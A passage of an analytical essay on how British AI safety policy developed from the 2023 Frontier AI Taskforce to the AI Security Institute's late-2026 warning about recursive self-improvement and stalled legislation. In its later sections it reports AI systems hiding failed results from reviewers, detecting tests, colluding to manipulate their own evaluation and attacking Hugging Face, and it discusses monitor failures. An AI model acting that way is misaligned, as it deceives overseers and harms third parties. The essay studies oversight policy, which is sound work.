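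Clifford may have mattered more than any single document, because he was involved throughout. The government had named him in April as its adviser on setting up the Taskforce. In The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), published two days before the summit announcement, he said the priority was to make sure people knew how to control the models, "because right now we don't". After the summit, he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, that much of what happened in 2023 came from Sunak's belief that there was only a short time to act. He also thought it helped that DeepMind was in London, which gave politicians access to people like Hassabis, but he did not credit the safety community.

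Another possible influence, *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), appeared in June, when Sunak was already changing course, so it came too late to have started the change. The report set out an AI strategy under the names of Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, and it may have helped make AI a cause for both parties.

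### Where the messengers got their ideas

Some of the other people who influenced the government had learned from the safety community. Open Philanthropy had helped to fund OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and later led Anthropic's first big funding round. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told Sunak that AI might be dangerous, they were partly repeating arguments that the community had spent years developing.

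On a visit to Beijing before the summit, Clifford heard researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI present their view of the risks, including models copying themselves and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He told ChinaTalk that their list was extremely similar to one he might see in an Effective Altruism Forum post, though he didn't know how much one had caused the other.

The safety community's arguments were not the only cause of the change. Hinton had spent decades building neural networks and could see for himself that the new models were improving faster than he had expected. People at the AI companies were seeing the same thing in their own work. Some of them would probably have become alarmed without reading anything by an effective altruist, though they might have described the danger differently.

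The word "frontier" has a similar history. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* that their July 2023 paper, written with many co-authors, introduced the term for highly capable models that could seriously threaten public safety. Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is closely linked to the safety community. Two of his co-authors, Jade Leung and Divya Siddarth, later worked with the Taskforce, which added "Frontier" to its name in September 2023.

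But Leung was at OpenAI when the paper came out, and later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft launched an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. By then the safety community and the companies used the same terms, so ministers could have taken the word "frontier" from either. Ministers had already turned to catastrophic risk in June, before the paper gave them a name for the subject.

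The safety community probably made Sunak more likely to choose to focus on frontier risk, mainly by influencing the people who influenced him. That influence took more than a decade to build and nobody could direct it towards a particular minister, so campaigners who hope to copy it should not expect results within a year.

### Who designed the unit

The Taskforce's structure came from the Vaccine Taskforce and owed little to AI safety. Hogarth told peers that Sunak's central instruction when offering him the job was to "rapidly build out a research team".

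Experienced officials ran the organisation around that team. Its director, Ollie Ilott, had led the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. The head of safety, Nate Burnikell, was a civil servant who had worked on the COVID-19 Taskforce and the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees, according to his official UK government biography.

The safety community's contribution was to shape the Taskforce's work. The April plan did not mention testing models for dangerous abilities. By September, such testing was the Taskforce's main purpose, and the Taskforce was working with ARC Evals, a team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center that had done these tests for OpenAI and Anthropic. ARC Evals tested for what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to copy itself to new computers, obtain what it needs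 to keep running and cope with attempts to stop it. The government could therefore start with an existing method, although it was new and unproven.

Technical knowledge also mattered when officials had to decide what they wanted from the companies. TIME reported that after Sunak announced "early or priority access", a small Downing Street team was still working out what that meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, though the tests they had in mind needed only a chat interface. They later conceded in private that the request had been a mistake.

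Using the companies' computers also meant that company staff might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. The companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers kept classified information out of the models. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, told TIME that they could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that gives expert help with the first can also help with the second. An official with no background in biology or machine learning would have struggled to devise this method or judge the answers.

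### Who joined

Hogarth had been in the job for 11 weeks by the time of his first report on 7 September. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, was joining as research director while keeping his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge was helping to plan the research before the summit. Other recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and three Californian safety organisations: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

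The advisory board was much less dominated by AI safety than the research team. In the same report, the UK government named seven members:

- Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer
- Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center
- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security
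- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor and medical leader
- Matt Clifford, the vice-chair

Only Christiano had made his career in the safety community, although Bengio had come to share many of its fears. The three security officials were at least as important to the board's character. Hogarth thought it was probably the first time that people like Bengio and Christiano had sat on a board with the head of GCHQ.

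Peers on the Lords committee were unimpressed by the Taskforce's range of expertise. Baroness Harding pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and said the Taskforce seemed to consist of a single discipline. Hogarth replied that he was just getting started and that start-ups that try to do everything at once tend to do nothing. He had put national security first because people were warning of serious risks there, and expected to work on other areas later.

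By the end of October he had broadened the team somewhat. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on governing advanced AI. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on ethics in machine learning, joined to help evaluate harms to society. She had long worked on the present-day harms that critics accused the Taskforce of neglecting.

The UK government's second progress report counted 11 partner organisations. They fell roughly into four groups:

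- **AI safety:** ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research
- **Security and biological risk:** RAND, Trail of Bits and Gryphon Scientific
- **Commercial AI and testing:** Faculty and Advai
- **Public participation and open-source tools:** the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenMined

The Taskforce brought in Apollo Research, which had launched in London only that year, to study loss of human control, including whether a model might deceive its testers. For cyber-attacks, it went to Trail of Bits, a security company whose expertise in hacking did not come from the safety community.

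### What the years of experience hide

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 years in June to 50 in September and 150 at the end of October. These numbers show that he was hiring quickly, but they leave out most of what an outsider would want to know.

The September total makes the team sound larger than it was. Five days later, Baroness Harding and the committee's chair pressed Hogarth for a headcount, and he said he had 10 people with real frontier expertise. That works out to an average of about five years' experience each. Hogarth did not explain how he counted part-time staff, which matters because Gal kept his post at Oxford and Krueger had only a temporary role. If part-time staff counted in full, a professor with 20 years' experience who worked one day a week would have added as much to the total as four people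 with average experience.

The October report gave no headcount. At an average of five years each, 150 years of experience would mean 30 researchers. But the technical team had only just passed 30 in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published nearly seven months later. Either the team hardly grew over the winter, or the October recruits were much more experienced than the first ten, or the total included people who were not full members of staff.

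The starting point also makes the growth look more dramatic. Hogarth counted one frontier researcher in a ministry of about 1,500 civil servants, but he did not count experts at GCHQ or the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI. The label "frontier AI" is also broad. Large language models had existed for only about five years, so some of those 150 years were probably spent on other kinds of machine learning.

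The measure of the Taskforce's expertise treats all experience alike, so a year at DeepMind improving a product counts as much as a year at Redwood Research studying how a model might escape control. It therefore cannot show what share of that expertise came from the safety community, which is its biggest problem as evidence of who caused the change.

### How the government competed for them

Hogarth told the Lords committee that some of the people he wanted had private-sector offers of ten times the government's salary. When Harding suggested that £100 million should buy quite a lot of researchers, he asked her how many he should have. The Taskforce's budget did not help much if civil service rules prevented him from paying very large salaries.

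He tried to attract people who cared about the work itself. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quoted an advertisement for a senior research engineer that asked for concern about the long-term effects of their work on society and excellent knowledge of training and testing the latest models. Few people met both requirements, and many of those who did were already in or close to the AI safety community.

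The safety community also did some recruiting for the government. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth wrote that, without his knowledge, researchers had been telling their friends to join and others had used their goodwill with company leaders to promote the Taskforce. A ministry cannot normally buy this kind of help, because it depends on people believing in the project before it has achieved anything.

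Clifford thought early success made later hiring easier. Good researchers wanted to work with other good researchers, and the new unit removed some of the obstacles they expected in government. He told ChinaTalk that recruits could see how their actions might have a large effect.

The same approach still worked in 2026, when pay for everyone except senior leaders topped out at £145,000. Many Institute staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages, according to the New York Times article in The Star, and some called their jobs a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, had come to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He led the team that tries to break through models' safeguards.

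### Where the supply came from

Britain had unusually many people who had studied these dangers before 2023, partly because donors had funded their work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival, and Open Philanthropy later became one of its main funders. The Centre for the Governance of AI grew out of the institute and became independent in 2021.

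Leung's career shows how this could lead to a government job. She helped found the governance centre and completed an Oxford doctorate on governing AI in 2019. She then went to OpenAI and joined the Taskforce in 2023. In 2024 she became the Institute's chief technology officer, a kind of job the British government didn't have when she started her doctorate.

Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn founded in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. It also had Krueger's research group, which Open Philanthropy had supported. London had DeepMind, where people had worked on AI safety for years, and a few newer organisations such as Conjecture and Apollo Research.

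Besides training individuals, these groups gave people with unusual concerns a way to make a living and meet each other. That let Hogarth find a large part of his team within a few months.

But British grants were only partly responsible. Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and ARC Evals are all in California. Gal had a successful career in ordinary machine learning, and Chowdhury came from a different tradition altogether. DeepMind grew with Google's money. Another government might therefore be able to recruit from the international community without first spending 15 years building its own, if it could persuade people to move.

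### What Britain would probably have done without them

Ministers would still have announced the £100 million in April if donors had never paid for AI safety research, because they had other reasons for it. This assumes that ChatGPT, the company chiefs' visit and Sunak's premiership had all happened as they did.

They might well have spent it differently. Lawrence told the Lords committee that the ministry had asked him to gather ideas for the Taskforce. His group proposed working closely with staff who used the technology, such as government call centre workers. "We did not have a defence idea," he said, because people in that field were hard to reach. A Taskforce that followed this advice would have looked much like the one described in the April press release.

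Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that released its models openly, told the same peers that the French government had recently put €40 million into open-source AI and €500 million into wider innovation in language models. He wanted Britain to do something similar, which would have helped his company. But the French example shows that an ambitious government could also respond to ChatGPT by paying people to build AI rather than test it.

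Without the safety community, Sunak might still have called a summit on AI's dangers, because he needed the company chiefs and the American government more than a research team. The Declaration could have looked much the same, since diplomats wrote it and it committed nobody to much. But the Taskforce's demonstrations would have been weaker or would have come from the companies, and Britain would have had less to offer in return for access to new models.

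The largest difference would have come afterwards. Without experienced researchers, the new Institute would probably have spent its first year or more looking for staff, or relied on intelligence officials and contractors. GCHQ knew a great deal about cyber-attacks, and Trail of Bits could have tested for them, but it would have been harder to find anyone outside the AI companies who could test whether a model might deceive people or escape their control. TIME found that the Institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before release. Without those researchers, the government would probably have tested far fewer.

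The supply of AI safety researchers was not enough by itself. The United States had more of them than Britain, and most of the companies were there too. But its institute had about a tenth of the British budget and did not sign early-access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024, 14 months after Sunak announced Britain's. Britain moved faster because its prime minister wanted a research team and people were ready to join it.

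The answer is fairly clear for the April decision, because most of the suspected causes came after it. It is also reasonably clear for the staffing, although Hogarth might have found more substitutes in universities than this account assumes. It is much less certain for the choice of subject. The public evidence about those six weeks is mainly press releases and people's conflicting memories. Several causes also led toward the same outcome, so removing one might have changed nothing, even if it had real influence. The briefing papers that officials wrote for Sunak before 24 May would help by showing whether he already planned to talk about catastrophe when his visitors arrived.

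## What survived two changes of prime minister

Sunak created the AI Safety Institute without an Act of Parliament, so the next prime minister could have closed it without one. In July 2024 he lost a general election to Labour, and Keir Starmer took over. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. The Institute survived both changes, as well as Burnham's breakup of the ministry that had housed it. Prime ministers' interest in catastrophic risk was less constant. Starmer talked about AI mainly as a source of growth and savings, and no prime minister again made human control of AI one of his main themes until autumn 2026.

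### The Institute under Starmer

Labour at first kept the Institute's leadership and most of its programme. When Ollie Ilott and Jade Leung reviewed its work in *Our First Year*, in November 2024, Ilott was director and Leung was chief technology officer. The staff studied whether AI systems could help with cyber-attacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether they could act without supervision, where their safeguards were weak, and how they affected society. Sunak's ministers had chosen roughly the same subjects.

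The researchers used several methods because no single test was enough. Automated benchmarks ask a model hundreds of questions to get a quick overview of its abilities. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios in depth with the model. Uplift studies resemble randomised medical trials. Novices or computer science students use AI on a task that could do harm, and the researchers measure how much it helps them. A model might answer exam questions about viruses very well but still be of little practical use to a beginner, and only an uplift study would reveal that.

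The Institute also gave away Inspect, its software for running such tests. By late 2024, other governments and some leading AI developers were using it. This influence doesn't depend much on who is prime minister, because people who have built their own tests on Inspect will probably keep using it.

The Institute's size is harder to trace than its leadership. Its technical team had just passed 30 people in May 2024, two months before the election. Rachovitsa's *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* later described the team as the world's largest working on the science of AI safety, and the Institute as the only well-funded one of its kind. In ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the Associated Press put the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British one's, which implies about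 $80 million a year for the Institute in late 2026. This is less than the Taskforce's original £100 million, but ministers had called that sum initial funding, so the difference doesn't prove a cut.

Starmer's government also planned to give the Institute a basis in law. Ilott and Leung called this a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. Two years later ministers still had no timetable for an AI bill, and the Institute still depended on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tested.

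### From Safety to Security

On 14 February 2025, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. A few days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris. Ministers said the Institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Rachovitsa, who teaches human rights law at Nottingham, tracked the change in the wording of the Institute's public material. "Societal impacts" became "societal resilience", which she found obscure. References to "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" disappeared, and language about keeping the public safe and secure replaced "public accountability".

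Rachovitsa objected because she distinguishes security from safety. She uses security to mean protecting AI systems and infrastructure from outside threats and malicious people, while safety covers every kind of harm, intended or not. If the Institute kept strictly to security, it would have to ignore both an unfair decision about someone's benefits and a model that escaped its developers' control without anyone attacking it. She concluded that the Institute now dealt only with security and that Britain had adopted American priorities. She added that risks will keep looking speculative as long as nobody studies them.

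Ian Hogarth took the opposite view, that the Institute had focused on security all along. This was true of much of the programme, but not of the grants for research on bias.

The new name also suited a government that wanted to spread AI through the economy and its own departments. *PM acknowledges ‘risks’ with increased use of AI in government* (Dunton, 2025) reports that, two months after the change, Starmer told the Liaison Committee of Commons select committee chairs that the risks of this plan had to be weighed against its "huge opportunities". Testing whether a model could help to make a weapon did not hinder that plan, but research into biased decisions might have, because the government was about to use AI for more of its own work. Ministers may therefore have found the Institute's national security work easier to defend, although this is a guess about their motives.

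The Institute's later work suggests that Rachovitsa was right about what it had lost but went too far in saying that only security remained. In May 2026 AISI published a report on whether and how AI systems might become harder to oversee, which can happen without the involvement of a criminal or a hostile state. In June it followed with a benchmark based on how real users ask whether they are dealing with an AI, so it was also still researching how models influence people.

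The renaming therefore set back the critics of 2023 more than it did the AI safety community. Ministers stopped much of the Institute's work on discrimination and other present harms. The Institute kept working on loss of control, which had seemed the more exotic worry at Bletchley Park, and its new name made that work sound like a matter for the security services.

### What the Institute could do by 2026

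By 2026 the AI Security Institute had a continuous record of tests going back to November 2023, which a new organisation could not quickly reproduce. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on the first two years of that record and found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. One of the report's measures is the length of the hacking tasks a model can finish on its own, defined as roughly the time a skilled person would need.

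In early 2026 the Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos models to find weaknesses before organisations used them in critical infrastructure. According to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, the Institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access, which they took as a sign of how far Anthropic trusted it. Cavanaugh was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which helped to supply the Institute's staff, but this connection doesn't affect whether the access was exclusive.

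The testers found Mythos substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model they had seen before. In April, while Starmer was still prime minister, his government used the result in an open letter to business leaders. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* adds that the Institute now thought capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. If models can finish a one-hour task today, doubling that length every eight months would bring them to slightly under three hours in a year, while doubling it every four months would bring them to eight.

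The Mythos tests are good evidence that the Institute worked as its founders had hoped. A company let government researchers examine an unusually dangerous model, the researchers learned something important, and ministers acted on it, even under a prime minister who preferred to talk about growth. But ministers treated the findings as a reason for firms to improve their computer security, and did not return to Sunak's larger question of whether people could lose control of AI.

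In September 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Institute test its newest model before release, a few months after singling it out for access to Mythos. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported that MPs had summoned four AI companies to ask whether such tests should become compulsory. The Institute had kept its expertise through two changes of prime minister, but companies could still withdraw the access it needed to use that expertise at any time.

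### The letter of 29 November

By the autumn, two people who had worked on AI for Sunak's government in 2023 were running the Institute. Henry de Zoete, the director, had been the Downing Street adviser who arranged for the government to hear the AI companies' warning. Nate Burnikell, the director of research, had been head of safety at the Taskforce. They sent their warning to Burnham in a four-page document, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

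They were worried about recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which came out with the letter, describes this as a loop in which more capable AI does more AI research, and the research produces still more capable AI. The Institute's staff use the term only for the point at which the loop needs no people. Developers had not reached that point. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and according to the primer, progress could slow down as well as speed up.

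The directors' first argument was that companies had already handed much of the work to AI. A German summary of the letter, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), lists their figures. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directed almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimated from the companies' internal data that models were now improving about twice as fast as a result.

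METR's estimate matters more than the other two numbers. Six days of agents' work may include a good deal of waste, and an AI can lead a quarter of a company's projects without leading the most important ones. A government needs to know how much faster the models are improving, and the letter's only estimate of that came from METR.

Their second argument was that human oversight was getting weaker at the same time. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on an internal platform. Automated monitoring had flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people had looked at about 50 of them. A company in that position has to rely on one AI to check another, so the Institute had tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could review another model's behaviour. Astra missed 19% of the known violations. It missed 51% when the testers also showed it the other model's written reasoning, which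 should have made the job easier.

Astra also made the Institute's work harder. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra suspected someone was testing it in 85% of runs, and that it also hid failed results from reviewers. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so a good result is less reassuring.

De Zoete and Burnikell thought that AI systems could take over the work of building AI and speed it up, just as people became less able to oversee those systems. They knew of no way to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their central judgement that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which they qualified in the same sentence with "though remain highly uncertain".

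The two British officials did not treat their uncertainty as a reason to wait. They wrote to the prime minister that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was under way, and they included test results. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar point nine years earlier, in his 2017 remark about the missing fire alarm.

One part of the letter casts doubt on the 2023 plan to test models before release. Companies were now using their best models internally for months before any government tester saw them, and might never release some of them. Sunak had won access to models before release because he expected the danger to begin when the public could use them. If the danger begins while a model is helping to build its successor inside the company, even a perfect test before release comes too late.

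### What Burnham did with it

Burnham had been thinking about AI for some weeks before the letter reached him. On the eve of the UN General Assembly in September, he told reporters that Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a worldwide agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that warnings from people who understood the technology had made Burnham think again, though he did not want to become a "doom-monger". He said Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relations with America, China and the EU and its expertise, including the Institute's. Sunak's supporters had made much the same case for holding a summit in Britain in 2023.

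In the last week of November, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, forced some of its services offline. On Saturday 28 November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research. The directors' letter is dated the next day. On Monday, Burnham had the letter published and went before the Liaison Committee.

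There he read out the directors' central sentence, including the words about their uncertainty. He told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, he added that it was not "all doom" and he did not want to be alarmist. Even so, he went further than Sunak, who had presented loss of control as an extreme and unlikely case.

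In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he announced an AI Cabinet Committee, a standing group of ministers, with himself in the chair. He also hoped to get the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. It would rest on four principles, which he called guardrails:

- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
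- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

He gave the Institute much of the work. Hogarth's team had demonstrated the risks to visiting ministers at Bletchley Park, and the Institute would now draft proposals for international standards for governments to negotiate over. Its staff would publish the proposals before the G20 met in Miami on 14 and 15 December, share their expertise with other countries, and help companies with independent evaluations.

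Burnham took his model from the financial crisis of 2008, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then carried them out at home. Gordon Brown was the last British prime minister to chair the group, and he made much of his reputation by doing so. The comparison makes the Compact look a little stronger than it is, because in 2008 banks were failing and every government wanted to stop it. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN that America would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control it.

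The American government had already started to organise against the idea. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) quoted a White House official who said Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. None of Burnham's four principles strictly requires a new body, since existing institutes could do the checking, so there may be room for a deal. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, also listed China's ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and warnings from technology companies among the obstacles.

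Burnham wanted agreement at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, a long timetable for a danger he called urgent, but he told MPs that the world could not wait until then to act. Judging by Burnham's first four months in office, Barker thought the plan might change dramatically (*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026). Burnham also wanted common international principles to come before a domestic AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

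The funding was less clear than the speech. Burnham's office pointed to £500 million from the Budget, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. The £500 million was for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but his office did not say how the government would divide it. That sum is several times what the Institute spends in a year, but most of it could go to ordinary computer security without breaking a promise. The Budget came before the hearing, so the letter cannot have prompted the spending.

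### Whether the Institute or the events moved him

If the Institute carried the concern about catastrophic AI forward from 2023, Sunak's work had an effect long after he left office. But AI also caused a great deal of trouble in 2026, and perhaps any prime minister would have responded the same way.

Burnham himself gave more weight to the events. He admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI its own Cabinet minister, and told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office in July. That month, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had worked together to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. At the end of November, Burnham told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous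 six months combined, and that AI tools had enabled the attack on the benefits department.

Starmer's record supports the same conclusion. He had the Institute for two years, with many of the same staff and the same interest in loss of control, yet he emphasised opportunities when he appeared before the Liaison Committee in 2025. An expert body inside the government was not enough to make a prime minister sound like Burnham. But much of what de Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham about had not yet happened when Starmer spoke.

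In September, several heads of state elsewhere issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response, called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. Burnham could have picked up the subject from that debate, or from Amodei and Hassabis, without reading a paper by the Institute.

The first evidence for the Institute is the timing of events. Its report on oversight came out in May, before the Hugging Face attack and before Burnham took office. Burnham announced his G20 plan in September, two months before the attack on the benefits department, so the plan cannot have been a response to that attack, though it might have been a response to the events of July. Enikos reports that some of Burnham's more technically minded colleagues scoffed on WhatsApp at his surprise. Presumably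 they had thought the issue was serious for some time, which suggests that some people in government had kept it in mind when prime ministers had not.

The content of Burnham's response also suggests that the Institute influenced him. He ordered reviews of every department's cyber defences, and his AI minister advised people to open a second bank account. He could have stopped there, but he also gave a speech about machines that build their own successors, a subject that an attack on a benefits system does not naturally raise. Someone had to connect the two, and the Institute's directors had done so in writing the day before he spoke.

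The companies might have made the same connection for Burnham. Amodei and Hassabis spoke to him before the directors signed their letter, and most of the letter's evidence that AI was doing AI research came from the companies' own figures. But the Institute could also offer its own test results, such as those for Astra. Burnham therefore had some information that did not come from the people selling the models, while Sunak had almost none when the company chiefs came to see him in May 2023.

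The events did not persuade every leader. Donald Trump had the same incidents to consider and a much smaller institute, and he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He differs from Burnham in so many ways that we can't learn much about the effect of an institute from comparing them. But "any prime minister" is still too broad a claim, since a British leader with Trump's views might have ignored the letter or refused to publish it.

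The events of 2026 probably explain most of why Burnham acted when he did. The Institute probably deserves more credit for what he said and for his having somebody to draft international standards within two weeks. Its founders in 2023 left behind people who could give a prime minister a well-founded warning and help him respond, but who could not make him listen before the danger was in the news.

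Better evidence could change that judgement, especially the briefings that Burnham received between July and his announcement in September. The Institute mattered more if its staff raised loss of control with him before the news from Hugging Face became public and he began planning then, and less if officials first asked for its advice because reporters were calling. It would also help to know whether the Institute's directors sent Starmer a similar warning after the Mythos tests. If they did and he kept it private, the difference in 2026 was the leader or the pressure on him, since the expert advice was already available.

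Another test is to compare governments. The leaders who signed the September statement had seen the same incidents, but not all of their countries have an institute that can test frontier models. If leaders without one proposed equally specific measures on self-improving AI, Burnham could probably have done so without the Institute. If they mostly asked for better cyber defences, the Institute made a difference.

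The coming year may provide the clearest answer, particularly if it is quiet. If cyberattacks fall during 2027 and the headlines stop, Burnham will either keep spending his time on the Compact, which would suggest he has a more lasting reason than alarm, or drop it because he was mostly reacting to events.

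## Whether attention to frontier risk became binding rules

By December 2026 Britain had no law aimed at the development of frontier models, though it had a respected testing institute and a prime minister who spoke openly about losing control of AI. People who wanted much stronger action on frontier AI could fairly describe most of what governments and companies agreed at Bletchley Park as cheap talk that committed nobody to anything.

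### The case that Bletchley was cheap talk

Greg Colbourn, who had complained that a moratorium was never considered, compared AI with nuclear power. He estimated that if people in the field accepted a 10% chance of catastrophe from human-level AI, they were accepting at least 1,000 times the risk that society allows from a reactor. He thought any sane regulator would forbid companies to build such a system, but governments instead discussed how to test the systems companies built.

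Nate Soares of MIRI judged that the safety practices ministers had requested from the companies were useful but insufficient. A company could meet the request by publishing a policy. The company chose its own danger thresholds, decided whether a model had crossed one, and could rewrite the policy later.

Nobody could enforce these commitments. A company could give the Institute a new model two days before launch, learn from the testers that it would help someone build a weapon, and launch it on schedule anyway. The company would arguably have kept its word, because the testing agreement set no minimum testing period and did not require companies to act on the results. A careless company could therefore sign as readily as a careful one, so signing is weak evidence that a company is careful.

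This argument is strong against the Declaration and the companies' promises but weaker against the Taskforce, which cost the government money. An agreement that requires little can also lead to one that requires more. Whether that happened in Britain depends on what ministers did when a binding rule would have meant giving up something they wanted.

### Two governments that put off legislation

After the summit, Sunak still held that the state should understand frontier AI before regulating it. In February 2024 his ministers published their overdue response to the white paper consultation. In it they accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once it understood the risks better, but they set no date, and they lost the election five months later.

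Labour had promised to go further, offering in its 2024 manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". But in the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and they did not list an AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, said he would legislate the following year to make the companies' voluntary agreements binding.

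In July 2025, Ritchie and colleagues noted that the government had promised to fill the regulatory gap Sunak left but had not yet done so. They proposed a regulator for the development of the most advanced AI that would use flexible principles instead of detailed rules. This partly answers Sunak's objection, because Parliament would not need to rewrite a general duty to manage severe risks every time the technology changed.

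### Copyright as a substitute for an AI law

By autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was arguing that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he said at Labour's party conference that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model of the usual kind. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

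The copyright argument starts from the fact that developers copy enormous amounts of text to train a model, much of it copyrighted. British law gives commercial developers no general permission to copy protected text for this purpose.

John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. Using other people's work without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be a crime. Buyers thought the minister was really describing how hard and expensive it would be to license so much material.

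Gregor Schmid, of the law firm Taylor Wessing, pointed to the picture agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the closest thing to a test case. Getty's claims included that Stability had copied its photographs to train an image generator. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain and dropped that claim.

Even if Narayan were right about the law, copyright would be a poor way to control dangerous AI. It protects the owners of text and pictures, so a developer that paid for all its training material could still train a model as powerful as it liked. Copyright also does little about a model trained in California and sold in Britain, which is how most frontier models reach British users. His argument is a better reason to think that nobody would build superintelligence in Britain soon than to think that the country was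 protected from it.

### Where a frontier AI law stood in December 2026

Narayan sounded readier to legislate on 12 October, when he said in a speech at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary." In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, he also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but no law required them to follow this advice.

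Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was more definite on 6 December. He rejected calls for a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, which he thought would be counter-productive. His main worry was that Britain would pass a law and then lose access to the best models. He said that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

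Reynolds was speaking six days after Burnham told MPs that AI was at a tipping point. In between, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. Reynolds's answer shows how far the government was prepared to go towards such a norm, which would still leave companies to decide whether to test.

In early December, nearly two and a half years after the election, the government had no frontier AI bill before Parliament. It wanted an international agreement before it introduced one.

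### What the cyber bill covers

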